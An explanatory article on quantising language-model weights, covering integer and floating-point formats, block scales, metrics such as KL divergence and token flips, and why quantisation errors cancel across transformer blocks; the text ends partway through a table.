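# Does the accuracy of a neural network's compressed weights matter for its predictions, and when are rough approximations good enough?

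## Weights, rounding and number formats

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Computers usually hold each weight in 16 or 32 bits. Quantisation means storing a network's numbers, or computing with them, on a coarser grid of allowed values that needs fewer bits per number, often 8 or 4. Every weight moves to a nearby grid point, so the quantised network computes a slightly different function from the one that training produced. The quantised network is compared with the original model, meaning the network before quantisation, which usually uses 16-bit numbers.

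The main reason to compress a network's weights is to reduce its size. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) gives the example of Qwen-3-Coder-Next, a language model with 80 billion weights that takes up 159.4 GB, far more memory than an ordinary computer has.

### From weights to next-token probabilities

A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products to get one output. It repeats this with different weights for each output, which amounts to multiplying the list by a matrix. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and they change with every input, whereas the weights do not.

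Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all the large ones are transformers, the architecture that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as standard. A transformer represents each token as a vector, its hidden state, and sends that vector through a stack of blocks. As Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, write it out, a block does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it:

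hidden state after block k = hidden state before block k + update from block k

Qwen3-32B, the 32-billion-weight model used in most of the experiments, has 64 blocks, so its final hidden state is the starting vector plus 64 updates. Each update depends on the hidden state before it, so an error in an early block carries into the input of every later block.

Each block includes attention, the step that brings in information from earlier tokens. For every token, attention computes two vectors, a key and a value, which the model uses to process later tokens. When generating text, the model stores these vectors in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text.

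After the last block, a matrix (the LM head) turns the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. With three tokens in the vocabulary and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

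Researchers score these probabilities with the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss, and lower is better for both. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

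### Rounding four weights

The weights 0.12, −0.50, 0.31 and 0.07 can each be stored as a 4-bit integer. Four bits allow sixteen codes, normally −8 to 7. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, leave out −8 so that the grid is symmetric around zero, and set the scale by dividing the largest weight, ignoring its sign, by the largest code. Here the scale is 0.5/7, or about 0.071, and it is also the rounding step, the distance between neighbouring values on the grid. Rounding to nearest means dividing each weight by the step, rounding the result to the closest whole number, and multiplying by the step again whenever the weight is needed.

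| Original weight | Divided by the step | Code | Weight after rounding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.68 | 2 | 0.143 | +0.023 |
| −0.50 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 4.34 | 4 | 0.286 | −0.024 |
| 0.07 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.071 | +0.001 |

Memory holds only the four codes and the step. No error can exceed half a step, here 0.036, because no weight is further than that from the nearest grid point. A smaller step would lower this limit, but the largest weight would then lie beyond the end of the grid and be clipped to the last allowed value. The explainer *Integer Quantization* (2026) describes the choice of step as a balance between rounding error and clipping error.

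At 4 bits, even one unused code makes a noticeable difference. If −8 were available in the example, the step could shrink to 0.5/8, and the four weights would become 0.125, −0.5, 0.3125 and 0.0625, all within 0.008 of the originals. This works because the weight with the largest magnitude is negative. In *Signed Symmetric Quantization for Few-Bit Integers*, Colbert, Dash and colleagues (2026) extend the method to groups where that weight is positive by making the step negative, which flips the grid. They report better perplexity and accuracy with no added overhead when the model runs.

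### Integer and floating-point grids

Values on an integer grid are evenly spaced, while values on a floating-point grid are close together near zero and farther apart away from it. This is because each floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a mantissa that sets its position within that size range. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give closer spacing. Names such as E4M3 give the number of each, in this case four exponent bits and three mantissa bits.

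| Format | Exponent and mantissa bits | Largest value | Next value above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 and 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0000001 |
| BF16 | 8 and 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 |
| FP16 | 5 and 10 | 65,504 | 1.00098 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 and 2 | 57,344 | 1.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 and 3 | 448 | 1.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 and 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| INT8 | none | 127 steps | 2 steps |
| INT4 | none | 7 steps | 2 steps |

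Of the two 16-bit formats, FP16 is more precise and BF16 has the wider range. Rounding to FP16 changes a number by at most 0.05%, and rounding to BF16 by up to 0.4%, but BF16 covers the same range as FP32. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute BF16's widespread use in training to that range, which includes very small and very large values that a narrower format couldn't represent.

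*Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (Siegert, 2026) shows both weaknesses with familiar quantities. Air pressure at sea level is about 100,000 pascals, which FP16 cannot represent. Air temperature is around 300 kelvin, and between 256 and 512 kelvin BF16 values are 2 kelvin apart, so storing a temperature in BF16 introduces an average error of more than half a degree. FP16 values in the same range are a quarter of a degree apart. To avoid both problems, Siegert kept the physical quantities in FP32 and converted only the network, which works on rescaled numbers of moderate size.

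### Block scales

FP4 has fifteen distinct values: zero, and 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 with either sign. These values need a scale that stretches or shrinks them to fit the weights, and the rounding error depends heavily on how many weights share one scale. If a 5.0 replaces the −0.50 in the four-weight example, the integer step grows to 0.71 and the other three weights all round to zero. A single outlier, a value many times larger than its neighbours, can do this to every other weight that shares its scale. Modern 4-bit formats therefore divide each matrix into small blocks and give every block its own scale.

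*OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) defines the industry standard that includes MXFP4. In MXFP4, each block of 32 FP4 values shares one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores each block's scale as an FP8 number with a fractional part. Because FP8 has a limited range, NVFP4 adds another scale for the whole matrix.

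Restricting scales to powers of two can increase rounding error, as the same four weights show. The standard's basic recipe gives them a scale of 1/8, which rounds them to 0.125, −0.5, 0.25 and 0.0625. The largest weight falls on the grid value 4, so the value 6 goes unused, and 0.31 is rounded with an error of 0.06. NVFP4 can use a scale close to 0.5/6 instead, which puts the largest weight on 6. The weights then become about 0.125, −0.5, 0.333 and 0.083, and the largest error falls to 0.023.

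Scales take up memory too. MXFP4 stores an 8-bit scale for every 32 values, which adds a quarter of a bit to each. *MXCode* (2026) therefore lists MXFP4 at 4.25 bits per value, and it lists NVFP4 at 4.5. NVFP4 also stores one extra scale per matrix, which adds a negligible amount of memory.

### Why fewer bits save memory and time

A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so a billion weights need 2 GB. Rose's 80-billion-weight example would shrink from about 160 GB to 45 GB if all its weights were stored in NVFP4. In practice the saving is somewhat smaller, because engineers usually keep the embedding tables, which turn tokens into vectors, and a few other sensitive parts in 16 bits (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, 2026).

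The speedup from storing weights in fewer bits depends on whether the computer is limited by arithmetic or by reading memory, a distinction made in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024). A model writing an answer for a single user is limited by reading memory, because the chip has to fetch the weights for each new token and does little arithmetic with each weight. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the bytes fetched to about a quarter, which helps even if the chip expands the weights to 16 bits before multiplying. With a very long text, reading the KV cache becomes the bottleneck instead.

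In training, by contrast, the same weights serve many tokens at once, so multiplications take most of the time. Lower-precision weights speed these up only if the activations are also low-precision and the chip has circuits for multiplying the two. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit matrices four to six times as fast as BF16 ones. This speedup applies only to the multiplications, so a whole model gains less.

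Even such chips do some of the arithmetic at higher precision. Their circuits multiply the 4-bit numbers, apply the block scales and add up the products in FP32. Siegert similarly observes that in 16-bit networks on current graphics chips, most of the error comes from rounding stored values, and little from the arithmetic inside a multiplication.

### What to round, and when

Weights are the easiest to compress because they are all known before the model runs, which leaves plenty of time to choose their scales. Activations depend on the input, so software must either estimate their scales from a trial run on sample data, typically a few hundred examples, or calculate them each time the model runs. The KV cache also consists of activations, but these stay in memory and the model reads them again at every later token.

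A common shorthand gives the bit width of each part. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4 means 4 bits for both. *ReQAT* (2026) also uses W4A4KV4, which adds a 4-bit KV cache. "A 4-bit model" could refer to any of these, although they involve very different amounts of rounding.

It also matters when the rounding happens. Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a finished model with little or no further training, so the network has little chance to adapt to the coarse grid. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest available value, and more careful methods adjust some weights to make up for the errors in others.

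Quantisation-aware training lets a network adjust to rounding. During training, the software keeps a precise copy of every weight but computes the network's output with rounded ones, so the loss includes the effect of rounding. It then applies the corrections to the precise copy. In the four-weight example, a correction of −0.005 to the weight 0.12 leaves its code at 2, but after three such corrections the precise weight is 0.105 and the code drops to 1. Without the precise copy, each of these small updates would be lost to rounding. When training ends, only the codes and scales remain.

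Kumar and colleagues say that engineers usually try post-training quantisation first and turn to quantisation-aware training if the model's performance drops too much. They distinguish both from low-precision training, which rounds the activations as well as the weights so that training uses fewer computing resources. Quantisation-aware training, as they define it, rounds only the weights and saves resources only once the model is in use.

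### Close weights and close predictions

Rounding the four weights to 4-bit integers introduces the same errors in the weights whatever the inputs, but the effect on the output depends on the inputs. If all four inputs are 1, the original weights and the rounded ones both sum to exactly 0, because the errors cancel. If the inputs are 2, 1, −1 and 1, the original result is −0.50 and the rounded one is −0.43, which is off by a seventh.

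Chen, Beyer and colleagues rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to NVFP4 and compared them with the originals using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity was about 0.996. It was almost as high when they rounded an untrained network of the same design, whose weights were still random. They also measured the hidden error, which is the difference between the hidden states of the quantised and original models on the same text. After the last block, this error was 5.5 times larger in the random network than in the trained one.

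To tell whether the accuracy of compressed weights matters, we need to know both how close the stored weights are to the originals and how close the two models' predictions are. Comparing the two lists of weights answers the first question, but answering the second requires running both models on the same inputs and comparing their outputs.

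## What counts as preserved behaviour

Researchers comparing a quantised model's outputs with the original's have to decide which outputs should match and how closely. The five common standards, from loosest to strictest, are the same benchmark accuracy, perplexity, next-token probabilities, most likely token at each position, and text. A model can come very close to meeting one standard and still fail the next.

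### From equal scores to identical text

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model gets right. On a multiple-choice question only the top-scoring option counts, so a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.9 gets the same mark as a quantised copy that gives it 0.6. Perplexity reflects the difference, because it depends on the probability the model gave each correct token.

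Perplexity is an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the original model gives two correct tokens a probability of 0.25 each, its perplexity is 4. A quantised model that gives them 0.5 and 0.125 also has a perplexity of 4, even though one probability doubled and the other halved. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports roughly this pattern in the change in each token's log-probability after quantisation. The changes looked like random noise centred on zero, and such noise leaves perplexity the same however large it is.

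Comparing the two models' probabilities at each position avoids the problem, because the measured differences are never negative and so can't cancel. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, explain it as the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. KL divergence uses the ratio of the two probabilities instead:

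KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is a token's probability in the original model and q is its probability in the quantised one. KL divergence is in nats when computed with the natural logarithm. Both measures are zero for identical distributions. Total variation can't exceed 1, but KL divergence has no upper limit.

A compressed model can give probabilities close to the original's and still have a different most likely token. The table shows two positions in a text for a model with a vocabulary of three tokens.

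| Original probabilities | Quantised probabilities | Most likely token | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.46, 0.49, 0.05 | changes from first to second | 0.04 | 0.003 nats |
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.86, 0.11, 0.03 | remains the first | 0.04 | 0.009 nats |

At both positions, 0.04 of the probability moves from the first token to the second. The most likely token changes only at the position where the two were nearly tied. But KL divergence is almost three times larger at the other position, because the second token's probability grows by more than half there, from 0.07 to 0.11.

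Quantisation causes a token flip when it changes the model's most likely token, and an answer flip when it changes the answer to a test question from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Neither kind of flip implies the other. A token flip may only swap one synonym for another, and a model can write hundreds of tokens before it reaches an answer.

If the model always picks the most likely token, a single token flip changes the text, and the new token becomes part of the input for every later prediction. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how often this happens with mild compression. The experiment took the original Qwen3-8B's answers to 15 prompts and fed them to a copy compressed to 5.7 bits per weight. This technique, called teacher forcing, keeps both models on the same text, so an early flip can't cause later ones. The two models agreed on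 more than 96% of tokens. Even at 98% agreement, a 100-token answer would contain two flips on average.

### How answer flips cancel

Dutta and colleagues were the first to report that compressed models can keep their accuracy while many of their answers change. They tested six quantisation schemes on seven benchmarks. In most cases accuracy stayed within 1% of the original's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or wrong to right. Only the least aggressive scheme, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, caused few flips. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have added 20–40% to the flips on multiple-choice tests.

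Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right balance because models are less confident in their wrong answers, which makes those answers easier to change. This offsets the fact that a right answer can become any of several wrong ones, while a wrong answer has to change to the one right option. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, Llama2-70b's top option led the second by an average of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

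Suppose a model with those rates starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. Quantisation makes 30 of them wrong and changes 53 of the 400 wrong answers. If a third of those 53 become right, the model gains 18 right answers, and accuracy falls by only 1.2 points although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. In practice, more than a third tend to become right because the remaining options aren't equally likely, so accuracy falls by less.

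Two models with equal accuracy can in principle disagree far more than this. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove that two models with 60% accuracy can both be right on as few as 20% of the questions, in which case 80% of the answers would flip. Their measurements are much less extreme. In one comparison, about 15% of the answers flipped, judging by their accuracy scores. They report a flip rate of 31.8% for it, but that figure includes questions that both models got wrong.

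*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) provides the best evidence on typical rates, from 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original on one task. The median flip rate was 12%, and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but some answers had flipped in 128 of those. Recent releases from one vendor flipped 4.8% of answers, compared with 13.7% for hobbyists' compressed versions of 2023 models. The vendor's accuracy changes were smaller by almost the same factor, so in both groups flips were about five times the net change in accuracy.

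Probabilities can change more than the accuracy loss or the share of flipped answers suggests. In one case from Qamar and colleagues, a 4-bit model lost 0.2 points of accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning and flipped 4.8% of its answers, while total variation at the end of the prompt was 0.56. They measured total variation over the whole vocabulary, so much of the change may be between tokens that don't affect the choice of answer. They prove that grouping tokens into answers can lower total variation but never raise it.

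### From changed probabilities to token flips

Reports on compressed models often give a KL divergence but not how many of the model's choices changed. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, worked out how to convert KL divergence into the number of changed choices, using 802 altered copies of 19 models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. The nine kinds of alteration included simple rounding, more careful quantisation, a quantised KV cache, pruning (which sets some weights to zero), removal of whole layers, and random noise. Teacher forcing kept each copy and its original on the same text.

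The share of tokens that flipped was close to the average total variation. The ratio of the two had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. So if the average total variation is 0.04, about 4% of tokens flip, whichever method altered the model.

Part of the reason is that a token can flip only if total variation at that position is at least half the leading token's margin over the runner-up. In the three-token example, the margins are 0.05 and 0.83, so a flip needs a total variation of at least 0.025 at the first position and 0.415 at the second. The actual value of 0.04 is enough only at the first. But this condition alone would allow several times more flips than Felicio observed.

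How often the model's top choice flips depends partly on how often tokens are nearly tied. Suppose only two tokens compete, and the leader's margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Moving 0.04 of probability between them changes the margin by 0.08. The choice flips if the margin was below 0.08 and the movement goes against the leader, which it does half the time. The flip rate is therefore 0.08 × ½ = 0.04, equal to the total variation.

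Felicio makes a similar argument using the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, and also gets a ratio of one. In real text, near-ties between the top two tokens are more common than in this idealised case, which raises the ratio, but other tokens account for some of the movement, which lowers it. These effects largely cancel out. This is a regularity of the models' output distributions, and it is not guaranteed for every kind of alteration.

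### Why KL divergence needs a square root

If the first position in the three-token example shifted twice as far, to 0.42, 0.53 and 0.05, total variation would double to 0.08, but KL divergence would quadruple, from 0.0034 to 0.0135 nats. The same happens with any small change, because KL divergence has its minimum, zero, where the two distributions are equal, and a smooth curve rises with the square of the distance near a minimum. Token flips grow roughly in proportion to the distance, and therefore to the square root of KL divergence.

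A large reduction in KL divergence can thus bring only a modest reduction in flips. Felicio compared 4-bit Gemma 3 models made with quantisation-aware training to the same models rounded to 4 bits in the ordinary way. The extra training cut KL divergence to between 29% and 57% of its value under ordinary rounding, but cut token flips only to between 55% and 77%, about as expected if flips scale with the square root of KL divergence.

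The relationship holds up to about 0.25 nats, which covers most of the 4-bit models in the study. Above that, more tokens flip than predicted, by a growing margin. The relationship fails with simple rounding to 2 bits, where 94–100% of tokens flipped.

Even within that range, the factor for converting KL divergence into flips varies fourfold between combinations of model and text. Most of this variation comes from averaging. If four tokens each have a KL divergence of 0.01, the mean is 0.01 and each square root is 0.1. If one token has 0.04 and the others have zero, the mean is still 0.01, but the average of the square roots is only 0.05, which implies half as many flips. Solutions to maths problems resemble the second case, because the model is almost certain of most tokens and a few account for nearly all the divergence. Total variation doesn't have this problem, since it grows in proportion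 to the change at every token.

This makes KL figures from different reports hard to compare. Felicio took pairs of altered models whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the model with the lower divergence had more flips.

| What the pair had in common | Wrong order by KL divergence | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same original model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
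| Same original model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports a median KL divergence of 0.49 bits per byte of text for 4-bit models. This can't be compared directly with Felicio's results, which are in nats per token.

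### Where the predictions failed

Felicio also ran two pre-registered tests, writing down the predictions before collecting the data. The first used eight of the same models on a new kind of text, Python code. For all eight, the square-root relationship held and the ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05, within the registered range of 0.76 to 1.29. That range was wide enough that passing was not very demanding, so the narrow spread of the results is more persuasive than the pass itself.

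Three other predictions, all about KL divergence, did badly. The first, that every compression method would stay within 5.5% of a shared curve, failed for all eight models, with deviations of up to 43%. The criterion was strict, since only 38% of the original data would have met it. Felicio also tried to predict the conversion factor from how unevenly the divergence was spread over tokens, but missed the 15% tolerance for five models. The third, about the ratio of total variation to the square root of KL at individual tokens, failed for four.

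The second test used three new models and included compressed versions running on real low-precision code, whereas the main study mostly simulated compression. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed within the expected range for 37 of 38 such versions. But on source code, the typical ratio fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and to just below its lower limit for Granite. Felicio also used the flips measured on one text to predict those on another. Total variation gave typical errors of 10–16%, compared with 34–53% for KL divergence, but Mistral-Nemo's error exceeded the registered limit of 10%. The test provides almost no evidence about FP8, because 10 of the 12 FP8 runs produced invalid numbers.

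### Do flips matter?

Dutta and colleagues argue that answer flips, where compression changes a model's answer, matter because a compressed model is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for the original. They also found that GPT-4 gave lower ratings to replies from models with more flips on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. The correlation is suggestive, but heavy compression could cause both the flips and the worse writing, so it doesn't show that flips are harmful when accuracy is unchanged.

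Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, object that answers flip even without compression. They ran Llama-3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions, then repeated the run, including with different software and hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers flipped, because the order in which a computer adds numbers affects how it rounds them. In their tests, the number of flips also barely distinguished a harmless change from a harmful one. An FP8 version flipped 8.7% of answers with no loss of accuracy, while using FP8 only for attention and the KV cache flipped 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

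One recommended way to check whether a model has got worse is to compare how many answers flip from right to wrong with how many flip from wrong to right. If the model hasn't got worse, the two counts should be about equal. With FP8 attention, roughly 1,240 answers went from right to wrong and 1,040 went the other way, an imbalance that would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 tries. This method, a version of McNemar's test, detected a loss as small as 0.3 points in a 70-billion-weight model.

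Failing to detect a loss is weaker than showing that there is none, since a small enough test detects nothing. Singh therefore proposes testing for equivalence: researchers state in advance how large a difference they would accept, then check that the true difference is very likely smaller. With conventional error rates, and assuming the two models are in fact equally accurate, this takes about

number of questions = 6.2 × answer-flip rate / (accepted difference)²

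At the median flip rate of 12%, it takes 1,855 questions to show that two models' accuracies are within 2 points of each other, and 7,420 to show that they are within 1 point. The required test size depends on the flip rate, so even someone who cares only about accuracy needs to know it. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with an acceptable difference set beforehand or the per-question results needed to check the claim. But of the 11 with enough information to assess, 10 were based on enough questions for a 2-point margin.

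Small divergences are a poor guide to which model gives better answers. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, compared 28 quantised versions of one model and 41 of another. Across all versions, lower KL divergence went with higher benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant. KL divergence still tracked how many answers flipped, but not whether the flips were improvements. These groups had only 16 or 17 versions each, and their scores were so similar that they would have been hard to rank by any measure. In a starker example from Felicio, two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B produced the same KL divergence and nearly the same rate of token flips on maths problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other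 raised it by 4.8.

A user who needs correct answers can therefore ignore flips that balance out, provided the test is large enough and resembles the real task. Other uses require the compressed model to give the same outputs as the original. Software teams run regression tests that compare a system's new outputs with saved ones, and a harmless rewording can make such a test fail. A service that reuses the original model's stored answers has a similar problem if it switches to a quantised copy, because new answers may not match the stored ones.

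In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and a large model checks them together and keeps those it accepts. Disagreement between the models slows generation. When both models always choose their most likely token, a token flip leads to a rejection. When they sample at random, the chance of acceptance is exactly 1 minus the total variation. Felicio tested this in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, with 12 pairings of a draft model and a large one. For models choosing their most likely token, total variation predicted the acceptance rate with average errors of 1.1–2.4%. Predictions from KL divergence were off by 2.5–5.1% on maths problems and by 18–22% on code.

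## Why small weight errors usually stay small in one prediction

Rounded weights are usually close to the originals. In Qwen3-32B, NVFP4 rounding introduces an error about 9.5% as long as the weights, treating each matrix as one long vector. But this doesn't guarantee that each layer's output will be close to the original output, or that the prediction will be close even if the layer outputs are. A common explanation of why quantisation works relies on both inferences.

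A layer's output can be far off even when the numbers are rounded quite finely. In *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, Kaliaperumal (2026) rounded the weights and activations of BERT, a small language model, to 8 bits. The model had been trained to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and its accuracy fell from 89.66% to 54.33%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. A few outlier activations caused the drop by widening the gaps between the rounded values available to all the others. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their main experiments by rounding only the weights.

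Small errors can add up even if every layer's output is close to the original. Each block adds its update to the hidden state, so the error in the final hidden state is the sum of the errors in all the updates. If 64 blocks each add an error of the same length in unrelated directions, the total error is about 8 times as long as one of them (the square root of 64). If the errors all point the same way, it is 64 times as long.

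Small changes to the weights aren't enough to keep the error small. Rounding changes the weights of both the trained and the randomly initialised Qwen3-32B by about 9.5%, but the random network ends up with 5.5 times the error in its hidden state, or 6.7 times relative to the hidden state's length. The relative error is also larger in the random versions of Qwen3-8B (7.9 times), OLMo3-32B (5.9 times) and Gemma3-4B (4.0 times). Something these models acquire in training must be limiting the error.

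### How errors cancel between blocks

Each block inherits an error from the blocks before it and adds a new one in its own update. The length of the combined error depends on the angle between them:

squared error after the block = squared inherited error + squared new error + 2 × (inherited error · new error)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. It is zero for perpendicular errors and negative for errors that point in broadly opposite directions.

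Suppose the inherited error is (3, 0) and the new error is (−1, 2). Their sum is (2, 2), which has a squared length of 8, matching the formula's 9 + 5 − 6. The squared length of the total error therefore falls from 9 to 8, even though the block adds an error of its own. If the new error had the same length but were perpendicular to the inherited error, the result would be 14. If it pointed in the same direction, the result would be about 27.

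In the random network, new errors are almost exactly perpendicular to inherited ones. The dot-product term is at most 0.16% of the new squared error in every block, so the squared errors add up. In the trained network, the term is mostly negative, and over the first 48 blocks it cancels 50.2% of the squared error that the new errors would otherwise add.

The hidden state also gets longer as it passes through the network, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured in Llama 3.1 70B. This reduces the effect of an error, because the model rescales the hidden state before the LM head and the error's size relative to the hidden state's length is what matters there. Chen and colleagues found that opposition between errors cancelled 63.4% of the growth in the square of this relative error over all 64 blocks, and the lengthening of the hidden state cancelled another 18.4%.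 In the random network, the two effects together cancelled 0.09%.

Chen and colleagues tested whether opposition keeps the error small, since these figures come from splitting the error into parts and don't prove that it does. They changed the direction of the new errors in blocks 17 to 48, where opposition is strongest, but kept their lengths the same. Turning each new error perpendicular to the inherited one made the final relative error 2.94 times larger. Reversing the new errors that opposed the inherited one made it 8.41 times larger. KL divergence between the two models' predictions also rose sharply in both cases.

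Removing the opposition is a fairer test of its contribution than reversing it, because reversal forces errors to reinforce each other, which doesn't happen even in the random network. Part of the damage from removal was indirect, because later blocks made larger new errors as the inherited error grew. The same experiment on Qwen3-8B gave a smaller but similar result, with the squared relative error rising 4.8 times.

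### Where the opposition comes from

A block adds new error because its weights are rounded and because its input is already slightly wrong. To separate these causes, Chen and colleagues also ran each quantised block on the original model's hidden state, which leaves only the effect of the rounded weights. The error from rounding had no consistent direction relative to the error already in the input. The error caused by the wrong input was of similar size, but it accounted for 99.9% of the new error's opposition to the input error. So when a block's input contains an error, the block's update changes in a way that partly removes it.

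This suggests that the source of the error shouldn't matter much. Consistent with this, rounding activations instead of weights, or using more careful rounding methods, produced nearly the same pattern of opposition across blocks. But the pattern didn't show which method was best. Output quality also depended on how much new error each block introduced, and stronger opposition didn't always go with better predictions.

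Unquantised models behave similarly. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates of neighbouring blocks, which it calls layers. In five of seven model families, a block's update tended to point partly against the previous block's update, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled one block's update, the next block opposed it more strongly.

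They also calculated a block's response to a small disturbance in each direction. If the response is −1 times the disturbance, the block cancels it, and if it is +0.5 times, the disturbance grows by half. In Llama 3.1 8B, the response was negative in about 3,000 of 4,096 directions, so a block would probably oppose an error with no particular direction more than reinforce it.

Models learn this behaviour during training. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent opposition in OLMo 7B after 5% of its training, but found it in the middle blocks by 21%. Chen and colleagues found almost no opposition between errors in untrained OLMo3 and Pythia models, and clear opposition by the end of training. Earlier, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reported that trained models, unlike randomly initialised ones, have regions of hidden states within which small changes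 barely affect the output.

It is less clear why training produces opposition. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that the network's layers move disturbed activations back towards regions that produce coherent text. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one block adds several possible features of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they didn't test this directly. They also found no opposition between neighbouring blocks in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Chen and colleagues didn't test either family, so it isn't known whether quantisation errors grow faster in them.

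Opposition can also fail at individual tokens. The recurrence figures above exclude positions where the lengths of the two models' hidden states differed by more than half at any block. These were only 0.28% of positions across all models and texts, but including them lowers the average share of error growth that opposition cancels from 50.4% to 30.4%, while hardly changing the average final error. Some of these positions produced badly wrong predictions and others didn't, so the cancellation figures describe typical tokens and may not hold for a particular one.

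Relative error also depends on the type of text. In the later blocks of Qwen3-32B, it grew faster on maths solutions than on ordinary web text, because the hidden states were shorter relative to the updates. When Chen and colleagues rescaled the updates to match the ratio on web text, the final squared relative error on maths fell by almost half.

### From the hidden state to token scores

In Qwen3-32B, the error that remains after the last block is about a quarter as long as the hidden state, averaged over three kinds of text. Most of it is a change in direction. When the hidden state reaches the LM head, it has rotated by about 12.5 degrees, though its length is off by only 3.7% on average.

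The LM head stores one vector for each token. A token's score is the length of its vector, times the length of the hidden state, times the cosine of the angle between them. Rotating the hidden state therefore affects a score only by changing that angle. The 12.5-degree rotation changed the angle by an average of just 0.16 degrees over the whole vocabulary.

The reason is the number of directions in which a vector can turn. In three dimensions there are two independent directions perpendicular to it, and we can choose them so that one leads straight towards a given token's vector. A 12.5-degree turn in a random direction changes the angle to that vector by about 8 degrees on average. The hidden state of Qwen3-32B has 5,120 coordinates, so there are 5,119 perpendicular directions, and still only one leads towards the token's vector. Almost all of a random turn goes in the others. For a small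 rotation, the average effect is

change in angle ≈ rotation × √(2 / (π × (d − 1)))

where d is the number of coordinates. With 5,120 coordinates the angle changes by about a ninetieth of the rotation, or 0.14 degrees.

The formula assumes that the hidden state is equally likely to turn in every perpendicular direction. The measured change is only slightly larger than predicted, so this assumption is a reasonable approximation for the average token, but it could be much worse for particular errors. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes models as more sensitive to disturbances in some directions than in others. An error pointing from the leading token's vector towards its rival's could change the prediction even if most other angles stayed the same.

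Trained networks do better than random networks of the same design because they start with a smaller error and their hidden states point more towards the vectors of the tokens they rank highest. This alignment makes those tokens' scores change by a smaller percentage, because the cosine changes slowly at small angles, while a score near zero can change by a large percentage. High dimension alone doesn't explain the difference, since both networks have the same number of coordinates.

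A 12.5-degree rotation multiplies every score by 0.976, the cosine of 12.5 degrees, which can't change their order. It also adds a change that differs from token to token. Under the random-direction assumption, the average size of this second change is:

| Angle between token vector and hidden state | Average change, as a share of the score |
|---|---|
| 60° | 0.4% |
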